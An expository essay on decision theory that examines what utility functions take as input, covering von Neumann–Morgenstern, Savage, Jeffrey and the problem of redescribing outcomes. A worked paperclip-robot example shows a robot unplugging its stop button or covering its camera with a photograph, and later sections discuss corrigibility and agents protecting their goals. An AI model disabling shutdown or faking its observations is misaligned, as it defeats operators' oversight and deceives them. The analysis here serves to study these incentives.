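# The domain and codomain of utility functions in formal models of agents

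## What a utility function is, and what its type says

A utility function is a rule that assigns a value, usually a number, to each thing an agent might bring about, with higher values for things the agent wants more. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person choosing a holiday, a firm weighing an investment, or a robot deciding where to move. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all model choice in much the same way. The modeller lists what might happen, assigns each possibility a value, and looks for the action with the best prospects.

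Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill tended to equate utility with pleasure. The modern notion is broader. In the lecture notes *Utility*, an outcome's utility measures how strongly the agent is motivated to bring it about, for whatever reason, so a soldier who knowingly dies in pain to save her comrades may still be maximizing utility. Computer scientists sometimes place the utility function outside the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the function defines the problem a designer has to solve, and the program that solves it need not contain the function.

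On either reading, anyone who writes down a utility function has to decide what it assigns values to and what sort of values they are. The first decision alone can determine whether a robot lets its operators stop it.

### Functions, domains and types

A function takes an input from one set and returns exactly one member of another. The set of permitted inputs is the function's domain, and the set in which its outputs lie is its codomain. A type signature records the two: f: X → Y means that f takes members of X and returns members of Y. The function that gives each city its population has the type

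population: cities → whole numbers.

Because a function returns exactly one value for each input, and Paris is a single input, the population function cannot return one number for Paris in the rain and another for Paris in the sun. For the weather to make a difference, the domain has to change, say to pairs of a city and a day. The domain of a utility function likewise determines which differences an agent can care about. If two situations count as the same input, every utility function on that domain gives them the same value.

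The codomain determines how values compare. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent with real-valued utilities can compare any two options. *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), gives the usual signature, in which the input is a world-state (a description of the environment at one moment) and the output is a real number. The page calls this an idealization, since most things people count as agents have no such function inside them.

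### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An agent that always knows what its actions will lead to needs only a ranking of its options to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that numbers can represent any ranking of finitely many options if the agent can compare every pair and the ranking contains no cycles. Any numbers that preserve the order represent the ranking equally well.

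To judge gambles, an agent needs numbers whose order and spacing are both meaningful. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of two items numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of items numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top item is renumbered from 5 to 10, the four items stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

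John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, showed where such numbers can come from. The first edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) discussed numerical utility mainly in qualitative terms, and they added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second. It starts from a set of outcomes, an outcome being whatever the theory attaches final value to. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. The theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

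- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

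Each of these axioms can be disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which someone who will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up where she began, with less money. Completeness is harder to defend. It requires an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. Continuity seems wrong to people when one of the outcomes is death. Many say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. The argument for independence is that only the parts in which two lotteries differ should affect the choice between them.

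The theorem then states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u: O → ℝ, from the set of outcomes O to the real numbers ℝ, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Here pₖ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome oₖ.

With finitely many outcomes, the proof constructs the function. It assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent, until only the best and worst outcomes remain. The overall chance of getting the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility.

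The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and who finds Bangkok just as good as the 3/4 chance of Cardiff described above. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second scale is four times the first, plus one. The theorem allows only changes of this form, u′ = a·u + b with a greater than 0, so u is unique up to a positive affine change. The relative size of the gaps between outcomes is a fact about the agent's preferences. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

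The theorem takes the set of outcomes O as given, and its proof uses only the agent's preferences over lotteries on O. The outcomes could be holidays, sums of money, states of a factory at midnight, whole futures, or lists of what a camera showed. (Other decision theories have their own candidates for the domain, such as Leonard Savage's consequences and Richard Jeffrey's propositions.) An argument that a rational agent must have a utility function over world-states therefore needs a premise beyond the four axioms about which outcomes the agent has preferences over.

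### States, trajectories, histories and policies

For an agent that acts over many steps, most candidates for O can be described with a few common terms. The right-hand column applies these terms to a robot that makes paperclips.

| Term | Meaning | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| World-state | A description of the environment at one moment | How many clips exist, whether the stop button is plugged in, what is in front of the camera |
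| Action | What the agent does at one step | Make a clip, unplug the button, stop |
| Observation | What the agent's sensors deliver at one step | The number of clips in the camera image |
| Trajectory | The sequence of world-states and actions from start to finish, observed or not | Everything that happened to the clips, the button and the camera, with everything the robot did |
| History | The agent's own record of its actions and observations | What the robot did and what the camera showed |
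| Policy | A rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history | "Make clips until someone presses the button, then stop" |

When an agent's sensors are imperfect, different world-states can produce the same observation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that checks a mailbox. Its sensor reports mail 92% of the time when the box has mail and 5% of the time when the box is empty, and from any other room it always reports that there is none. In a fully observed problem, the agent always knows the current state, and its policy can then often depend on that state alone.

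The gap also explains why policies and utility functions can have different domains within one model. An agent can only act on what it has seen and remembered, so a policy takes histories as input. People who evaluate the agent usually care about what really happened, so Boutilier and colleagues define value over trajectories. The two meet in a formula. Each policy π, together with the way the environment works, gives a probability to every trajectory τ, and the expected value of the policy is

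EV(π) = the sum, over all trajectories τ, of V(τ) · Pr(τ | π).

This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula again, with trajectories as the outcomes and each policy as a lottery over them. A fixed list of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes counts as a very simple policy.

Authors do not use these words uniformly. Boutilier and colleagues treat "trajectory" and "history" as synonyms and add adjectives where the difference matters ("system trajectory", "observable history"). *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls a sequence of world-states a "state history", although the agent may never have seen those states. A type signature is a safer guide than the noun, and the published signatures vary:

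- In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022), utility has the type u: W → [−1, 1], where W is a set of single worlds and [−1, 1] is the range of numbers from −1 to 1.
- In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), it is u: H → [0, 1], where H is the set of finite histories of actions and observations.
- In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, it is a function from sequences of world-states to the real numbers.

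The difference between [−1, 1] and [0, 1] is trivial, because doubling a utility and subtracting 1 turns the second range into the first. No rescaling removes the difference between W and H, which is substantive. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* invokes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for its function on worlds, but the theorem would apply equally well to a function on histories. Some models have no world-states. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines an environment as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history so far and the agent's action, without referring to an underlying state.

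### The paperclip robot

Suppose the robot has a camera pointed at its output tray and a stop button that its operator will press once the robot has made three clips. It can choose among three plans and knows what each will lead to.

Under "comply", the robot makes three clips, the operator presses the button, and the robot stops, so there are 3 clips and the camera shows 3. Under "picture", the robot makes nothing and covers the camera with a photograph of ten clips, so there are 0 clips and the camera shows 10. Under "disconnect", the robot unplugs the button, makes five clips while the operator presses it to no effect, and plugs the button back in, so there are 5 clips and the camera shows 5.

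A utility function could take the final world-state and return the number of clips in it. Another could take the final observation and return the number of clips in the image. A third could take the whole trajectory and return the number of clips made, minus 10 if the button was ever out of its socket.

| Plan | Utility over final clips | Utility over observations | Utility over trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
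| Comply | **3** | 3 | **3** |
| Picture | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| Disconnect | **5** | 5 | −5 |
| Best plan | Disconnect | Picture | Comply |

All three functions reward clips, but each recommends a different plan. The function of the final count favours "disconnect" because the count doesn't show that the button was unplugged and later put back. Of the three inputs, only the trajectory includes the moment when the button was out. The function of the camera image favours "picture" because a photograph of ten clips produces the same image as ten real clips. A function of the image alone can't deduct points for covering the lens, but a function of the robot's full history could, because the history also contains the robot's actions.

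A robot that maximizes the expected value of any one of these functions satisfies all four axioms over lotteries on the corresponding outcomes, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one function over another. Once someone has chosen the outcomes, the theorem does constrain the numbers assigned to them. With trajectories as outcomes, the values 3, 0 and −5 imply that the robot is indifferent between "picture" for certain and a lottery with a 62.5% chance of "comply" and a 37.5% chance of "disconnect", since 0.625 · 3 + 0.375 · (−5) = 0. Adding 5 to each value and dividing by 8 gives 1, 0.625 and 0, which describe the same preferences.

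Two policies can differ even if nobody presses the button. Suppose both have the robot make clips, but one would have it stop if someone pressed the button and the other would have it carry on. With no press, both policies produce the same actions and world-states, and therefore the same trajectory, to which any utility function over trajectories assigns a single value. If there were a small chance of a press, the policies would be different lotteries over trajectories, and a utility function over trajectories could distinguish them by what happens after a press. If the robot is certain that no press will come, their expected utilities are equal. Yet the operator may well care which policy her robot has. The difference is part of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. In a run where nobody tests that disposition,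 it shows up only in the policy.

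## Outcomes, consequences and propositions as the domain

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the probabilities in its lotteries are known, but in most decisions the agent isn't given them. Two later theories derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, which requires specifying the objects of those preferences in more detail. Leonard Savage's theory divides a decision into acts, states and consequences, and only consequences have utilities of their own. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and every proposition the agent thinks possible has a utility.

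### Savage's acts, states and consequences

The statistician Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, defines a state of the world as a description that leaves no relevant aspect of the world undescribed. The "world" can be as small as one egg, which is either good or rotten, or as large as the entire past, present and future of the universe. A state in this sense can therefore span all of time, unlike a world-state. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person who decides. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. With S for the set of states and X for the set of consequences, an act has the type

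f: S → X.

In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The table gives the consequences of three acts, with illustrative utilities in brackets.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
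| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (7) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

The value of an act is its expected utility,

V(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the agent's own probability for state s and u: X → ℝ is a utility function on consequences alone. If the cook is 90% sure that the egg is good, the bowl is worth 9, the saucer 8.8 and the bin 7.1. At 80% the saucer is best, with 8.6 against 8 for the bowl.

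This format can represent quite complex decisions. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, there are four states instead of two. If a spoiled omelet would call for another decision, "break it into the bowl" stands for several acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", so an act can be a whole policy. In the extreme case, Savage imagines a person who makes only one decision, how to live. He calls the idea "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand but uses it to analyse smaller decisions.

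Savage's seven postulates concern preferences between acts. The first requires a complete and transitive ranking. The second formalizes the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences cannot affect the choice between them.

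The theory infers probabilities from preferences between bets. If the cook would rather bet on the egg being rotten than on a coin landing heads, with the same prize for either bet, she treats "rotten" as the more likely event. The fourth postulate requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize. According to the summary of the theorem in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017), any preferences that satisfy the postulates determine a unique probability distribution over states and a utility for each consequence, unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Savage chose not to assume that utilities have upper and lower limits, but he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later discovered that the postulates imply such limits.

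### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage defines a preference between two consequences by comparing two constant acts, which are acts that have the same consequence in every state. The cook prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg omelet if she prefers the act that always produces the first to the act that always produces the second. But in one state the sixth egg is rotten, and nothing she can do with these eggs produces a good six-egg omelet. The first act is therefore impossible, but her preferences still have to cover it. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) calls this assumption highly problematic and points out that it isn't among Savage's seven postulates.

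The difficulty grows as consequences become more detailed. Suppose the paperclip robot is unsure whether its operator will press the stop button, and its consequences are whole trajectories. One of them is "the operator presses the button and the robot stops". The constant act for this consequence assigns it to every state, including the one in which the operator never presses the button. A Savage-style robot with utilities over trajectories would have to rank this contradictory act against other acts.

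Some theorists have tried to do without constant acts. *Context-dependent Utilities* keeps only the first six postulates and covers a smaller set of acts, which leaves out certain scenarios with infinitely many parts. Fishburn's theory avoids constant acts by using preferences between acts given various conditions, but Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects that it needs acts just as strange. For any two events, the theory requires some act that the agent would prefer on the condition that the first event happens rather than the second. If the first event is an asteroid that destroys all life within five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness, no such act comes to mind.

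### Value that depends on the state

Since u takes only consequences as input, each consequence must have the same value in every state. Everyday consequences often don't. In an example of Savage's, a person about to go on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage's third postulate forbids such reversals between consequences. He replies that the consequences in his sense are experiences, such as "a refreshing swim with friends" or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit. These experiences have the same value in every state.

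In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann (1987) pressed the objection with the case of a man who loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. He may think she is exactly as likely to survive as a coin is to land heads and still prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her.

Suppose the husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and that winning $100 adds 3 units of utility if she lives and 1 if she dies. A $100 bet on her survival then adds ½ · 3 = 1.5 units of expected utility, a bet on her death adds ½ · 1 = 0.5, and a bet on the coin adds 1. The table compares him with two other husbands.

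| Husband | Chance she lives | $100 if she lives | $100 if she dies | Bet on survival | Bet on coin | Bet on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money means less to him as a widower | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimist, money means the same either way | 3/4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pessimist, money means far less as a widower | 1/4 | 6 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three disagree about her chances, but they value every bet identically. This can happen whenever utility has the type u: S × X → ℝ, which takes a state and a consequence as input. The value of an act f is then the sum over states of P(s) · u(s, f(s)). Doubling the probability of one state relative to the others and halving every utility in that state keeps these products in the same proportions, so choices between acts cannot show which probabilities and utilities are the true ones.

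Savage's theorem selects the optimist because, of the three, only his utility does not depend on the state. Yet the first husband can satisfy every postulate. He prefers $100 to nothing in both states, as the third postulate requires, and if every sum of money would be worth a third as much to him if his wife died, his preferences between bets match the optimist's exactly. The theorem would then assign him a probability of 3/4 that his wife survives, although he believes the probability is 1/2.

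Savage had found this gap himself. His section on "small worlds" deals with everyday decisions whose supposed consequences, such as owning a convertible, have uncertain results of their own. He shows that preferences in a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. If Q(B) is the probability that the choices seem to reveal for an event B, then

Q(B) = P(B) · (average advantage of a better prize over a worse one if B happens) ÷ (average advantage overall).

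For the husband this gives ½ · 3 ÷ 2 = 3/4. Savage thought people would rarely be misled in this way, but he had no practical test for it and called that "ground for caution".

As in the picnic example, the remedy is to redescribe the consequences. "$100" becomes "$100 with my wife alive" or "$100 as a widower", and each has the same utility in every state. This removes the state-dependence but makes constant acts harder to accept, because the theory then requires an act that delivers "$100 with my wife alive" even in the state in which she dies. In his reply to Aumann, Savage granted that the difficulties were serious and said that he would live with them until something better came along.

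Another approach accepts the larger domain S × X. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) takes this approach in Savage's tradition. Any theory with this domain needs information beyond ordinary choices between acts to single out one probability, because those choices are consistent with all three husbands. This doesn't matter for an agent that only has to choose, but it is a problem for an observer who wants to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

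### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out his alternative in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The domain of his utility function consists of propositions, which are things that can be true or false. The lecture notes *Utility* give a reason for this choice. People say that they want tea, but a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe wouldn't satisfy them. They want it to be true that they drink tea. Logically equivalent propositions count as the same input, so "I drink tea but not coffee" has the same utility as "I drink tea or coffee, but not coffee".

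Jeffrey's word for the utility of a proposition is "desirability", written des. Suppose the propositions B₁, …, Bₙ divide up A, so that exactly one of them is true if A is true and none is true otherwise. Then

des(A) = the sum, over all i, of P(Bᵢ | A) · des(Bᵢ),

where P(Bᵢ | A) is the probability of Bᵢ given A. The desirability of A is thus an average over the ways in which A could be true.

Take a picnic that will be in one of three parks. The three parks come from *Utility*, and the numbers are illustrative. Alder Park has probability 1/4 and desirability 4, Buckeye Park has 1/4 and 0, and Cedar Park has 1/2 and −2. If Cedar Park is ruled out, the other two are equally likely, so

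des(Alder or Buckeye) = ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2.

The weights must be conditional on A. With the original probabilities of 1/4 each, the sum would be 1, and every improbable proposition would have a desirability close to 0 merely because it was improbable. The proposition that the picnic will be in one of the three parks is certain, and its desirability is ¼ · 4 + ¼ · 0 + ½ · (−2) = 0. Desirability therefore works like the value of a piece of news. Learning that the picnic is in Alder Park is good news, while learning something already known is neither good nor bad.

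The same formula applies to acts. "The cook breaks the egg into the bowl" can be true whether the egg is good or rotten. If she is 90% sure that the egg is good, whatever she does with it, the desirability of the act is 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, the same value as in Savage's theory.

Jeffrey's theory needs no constant acts, because it never pairs a consequence with a state in which it couldn't occur. The theory also allows for state-dependence, since "I win $100 and my wife lives" and "I win $100 and my wife dies" are separate propositions, and the money can add a different amount of desirability to each. The domain can even include propositions about how an agent would behave in situations that never arise. The paperclip robot's operator could give "the robot would stop if someone pressed the button" a higher desirability than its negation, even if she were certain that nobody would press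 the button.

### A domain without a finest level

Jeffrey's theory rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. His 1967 paper, *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, explains when an agent's preferences among propositions come from a probability and a desirability. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lists the main conditions as averaging, impartiality and continuity. Averaging requires that if A is better than B and the two can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them.

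Impartiality makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose that A and B are equally good, that C is worse, and that no two of the three can be true together. "A or C" is then worse than A, and the difference is larger the less likely A is relative to C. So if "A or C" is as good as "B or C", A and B are equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result for every C that is better or worse than A and B.

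The theorem also requires an atomless algebra. An algebra of propositions is a collection that also contains every negation, conjunction and disjunction of its members. An atom is a proposition in the algebra that is possible but that no further detail in the algebra could divide. In an atomless algebra every possible proposition divides into more specific ones: "the picnic is in Alder Park" divides into "in Alder Park in the rain" and "in Alder Park without rain", and so on without end. The type of desirability is then

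des: possible propositions → ℝ.

Defining utility on propositions doesn't require a set of complete worlds or final outcomes. The agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski uses this to argue against defining utility on complete worlds. A proposition's desirability only has to equal the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the mutually exclusive cases it divides into, at every level of detail.

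The theorem requires the agent to have complete preferences over an atomless algebra, which is infinite. No real agent has considered so many propositions. Joyce defends both requirements by reading them as conditions on how an agent's actual preferences could be extended. A rational agent may have gaps in its preferences, provided it could fill them in without inconsistency. He doesn't think this defence works for constant acts, since a reasonable agent may regard those as impossible.

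### One ranking, several probabilities

Jeffrey's theory recovers less about an agent's beliefs than Savage's does. Here are the three parks again, with a second set of numbers for the same person.

| Proposition | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1/4 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Alder or Buckeye | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 | 4/3 |
| Buckeye | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Alder or Cedar | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
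| Buckeye or Cedar | 3/4 | −4/3 | 1/2 | −2 |
| Cedar | 1/2 | −2 | 1/4 | −4 |

Both sets obey the averaging formula and rank the propositions in the same order. But Cedar Park is twice as likely as Alder Park in the first set and half as likely in the second. Her preferences among these propositions therefore don't determine which park she thinks is more likely.

The second set comes from the first by a simple rule. With the desirability of a certain proposition fixed at 0, choose a number c, here 1/4, and let

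P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · des(A)) and des′(A) = des(A) ÷ (1 + c · des(A)).

The rule works as long as 1 + c · des(A) is positive for every possible proposition A. The new desirability rises with the old one, so the ranking doesn't change. The product of probability and desirability also stays the same, which preserves the averages. These changes, combined with the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit, are fractional linear transformations. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes the cases in which they arise from those in which the probability is unique.

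The probabilities are unique again if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, because every c other than 0 then makes 1 + c · des(A) negative for some proposition. A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives this condition and one alternative, which is to treat judgments that one proposition is more likely than another as basic, alongside preferences. Savage's theory requires bounded utilities, so it can't use the first condition. It gets unique probabilities by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which Jeffrey does not assume.

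Opinions differ on how much this matters. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats it as a formal version of the familiar problem that observed behaviour doesn't determine what someone believes and wants, and tries to solve it using attitudes to conditional information. The commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sees it as a built-in way to represent imprecise beliefs.

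### Probabilities for one's own acts

Jeffrey's acts are propositions, so his agent assigns probabilities to them as it does to any other proposition. Savage's acts are functions from states to consequences, and his agent assigns probabilities only to sets of states.

Savage's separation works only if the states don't depend on the act. Suppose a student must decide whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 10 to her if she doesn't study and 8 if she does, while failing is worth 2 if she doesn't study and 0 if she does. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying is better by 2 in each, so studying can't be the better choice if the probability of passing is the same for both acts. The modeller has to find other states, such as "she will pass only if she studies". Allan Gibbard made this requirement explicit when he adapted Savage's theorem. As Joyce reports, Gibbard's agent must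 be certain that the states are independent of what she does, and certain of everything good or bad that would accompany each act in each state.

Jeffrey's theory can be applied to the exam without new states, because its probabilities are conditional on the act. If the student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, studying is worth 0.9 · 8 = 7.2 and not studying 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 2 = 3.6. But an act can be evidence for something it doesn't influence, and conditional probabilities reflect that too. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an extra $1,000, but doing so is a sign that an accurate predictor has already withheld a much larger sum. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives a higher value to leaving the $1,000 than to taking it. Causal decision theorists reply that taking it can't affect what the predictor has already done. Joyce proved a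 representation theorem that applies to both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory. In his view, the two share a theory of value and differ about how an agent should suppose that she performs an act. An agent's acts can therefore be propositions in the domain of her utility function even if she is a causal decision theorist.

Another problem arises once an agent has made up her mind. Suppose the picnicker gets to choose the park and becomes certain that she will choose Alder. "The picnic is in Alder Park" now has probability 1, so it must have the same desirability as any other certain proposition. She preferred Alder to the status quo before she decided, but now she is indifferent between them. The alternatives have probability 0, so the averaging formula does not assign them a desirability. Jeffrey replied that we should compare the status quo before the decision with the status quo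 after it. On a fixed scale, the desirability of her status quo has risen from 0 to 4.

Joyce accepts the reply but objects that, once the agent is certain she will choose neither Buckeye nor Cedar, she still can't say that Buckeye would have been better. People make such comparisons when they justify a decision. His solution is to take conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(B | A) can have a value even when P(A) is 0.

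The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi rejected probabilities for the options an agent is currently deciding between. In one of Spohn's arguments, someone offers the picnicker good odds on "I will choose Alder Park". She can take the bet and then choose Alder Park to win it, so the odds she accepts reflect what she is willing to do and are a poor measure of what she expects. The argument has less force for later choices. Whether she should buy a train ticket today can depend on how likely she is to make the trip next month, and an agent that plans ahead needs some estimate of what it will do. If Spohn and Levi are right about present options, those options can't belong to the same algebra as the propositions the agent assigns probabilities to, and the theory must separate acts from states, as Savage's does.

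## How finely outcomes may be described

Savage and Jeffrey both deal with awkward cases by describing outcomes in more detail. Owning a bathing suit becomes a swim with friends, and "$100" becomes "$100 as a widower". Each step is reasonable by itself, but neither theory limits how much detail can be added. If an outcome may include everything that happens and everything the agent does, any behaviour fits some utility function, so the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility rules nothing out.

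### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy π that prescribes a single action after each history, and suppose that trajectories also record what the agent observes. Define

U(τ) = 1 if every action in τ is the one π prescribes, and U(τ) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, however random its environment is, because it always does what π prescribes for whatever it has just observed. No policy can have an expected utility above 1, so π is optimal. Any other policy has an expected utility of 1 minus its probability of departing from π at some point.

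In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) used a construction of this kind against a common argument about advanced AI. He notes that others had given the construction before him. The first half of the argument, which Bales sets out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, concludes that we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The usual reason is that an agent that violates the axioms follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes certainly does better. The second half adds that expected utility maximizers are dangerous because they will gather resources and protect their goals from change.

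Shah objects to inferring that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it maximizes a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his objection as two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

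### Twitching, and paying to go in a circle

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each maximizes U for its own policy, and nobody can exploit them. Shah allows that such an agent could even be intelligent, with an accurate model of the world that doesn't affect its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but this depends on the builders and doesn't follow from the axioms.

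The form of the function can change which policy is optimal. Shah's version gives 1 point for every step at which the agent does what the policy prescribes. Suppose the twitching robot is due to run for ten steps, but a twitch at step 3 would cut its own power cable. If it twitches at step 3, it gets 3 points and stops running. If it holds still at step 3 and twitches at every other step, it gets 9. So always twitching isn't optimal under this version, because protecting the cable scores higher. The all-or-nothing version gives 1 to the robot that cuts its cable and 0 to the one that holds still. Until a twitch would cut the cable, a robot that wants as many twitches as possible behaves the same as one that merely twitches, though only the first has a reason to protect itself.

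An agent might start with item A and pay a penny each time to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. The table shows the properties a utility function would need for the agent to prefer each swap to keeping what it has.

| Domain | What the three swaps require | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Item held | u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B), u(A) > u(C) | No |
| Item held and pennies spent | u(B, 1) > u(A, 0), u(C, 2) > u(B, 1), u(A, 3) > u(C, 2) | Yes, if it prefers A with three pennies fewer to A |
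| Trajectory | The full circle has a higher utility than any other trajectory | Yes |

Only the first domain makes the behaviour inconsistent. In the second, the agent has an odd taste for spending pennies, and objecting to that taste requires the premise that money is worth having. In the third, the agent may simply value the trip. A tourist who pays to fly from London to Paris, then to Rome and back to London, also ends up where she began with less money, but we don't conclude that the airlines have used her as a money pump.

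A utility function over trajectories can make an agent indifferent to randomizing, but it can't make randomizing strictly better than every deterministic policy unless the trajectory records how the choice was made. This is because the expected utility of a randomized policy is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so at least one of those is as good or better.

### The parent's coin

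Economists had run into this problem long before anyone discussed it for robots. Peter Diamond raised a case in 1967, which Mark Machina later told as a story about a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright, because a toss is fair.

If the outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", no utility function represents her preferences. Her indifference means both outcomes have the same utility, say k, so the toss is worth ½k + ½k = k, the same as giving the treat to either of them outright. But she prefers the toss, so her preferences violate independence, even though they seem reasonable.

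The usual solution is to include fairness in the description of the outcomes. If a treat that a child wins by a fair toss has utility 1 and a treat that the mother hands over without a toss has utility 0, then the toss is worth 1 and the alternatives are worth 0. In Machina's version, the coin lands in Abigail's favour, and Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again because she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat. His mother answers that he has had his chance. Her answer makes sense if her utility function takes the earlier toss into account, but not if it depends only on who ends up with the treat.

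This repair requires the mother to rank an impossible prospect. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "Abigail wins the treat by a fair toss" with probability 1. That lottery is impossible because a toss that Abigail was certain to win would not be fair. Savage's constant acts raise the same difficulty.

Decision theorists have a similar dispute about risk. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that people can rationally maximize "risk-weighted" expected utility, which lets them give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. She holds that expected utility theory can't capture these people's preferences. Richard Pettigrew argues that it can. One way to capture them is to count the gamble's riskiness as part of every outcome it might produce, which again leaves open what should count as part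 of an outcome.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

The philosopher John Broome looked for a limit. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. His preferences go round in a circle, though he can explain every one of them. They stop being circular if "home" is two outcomes:

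home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home as a coward,

where ≻ means "is preferred to".

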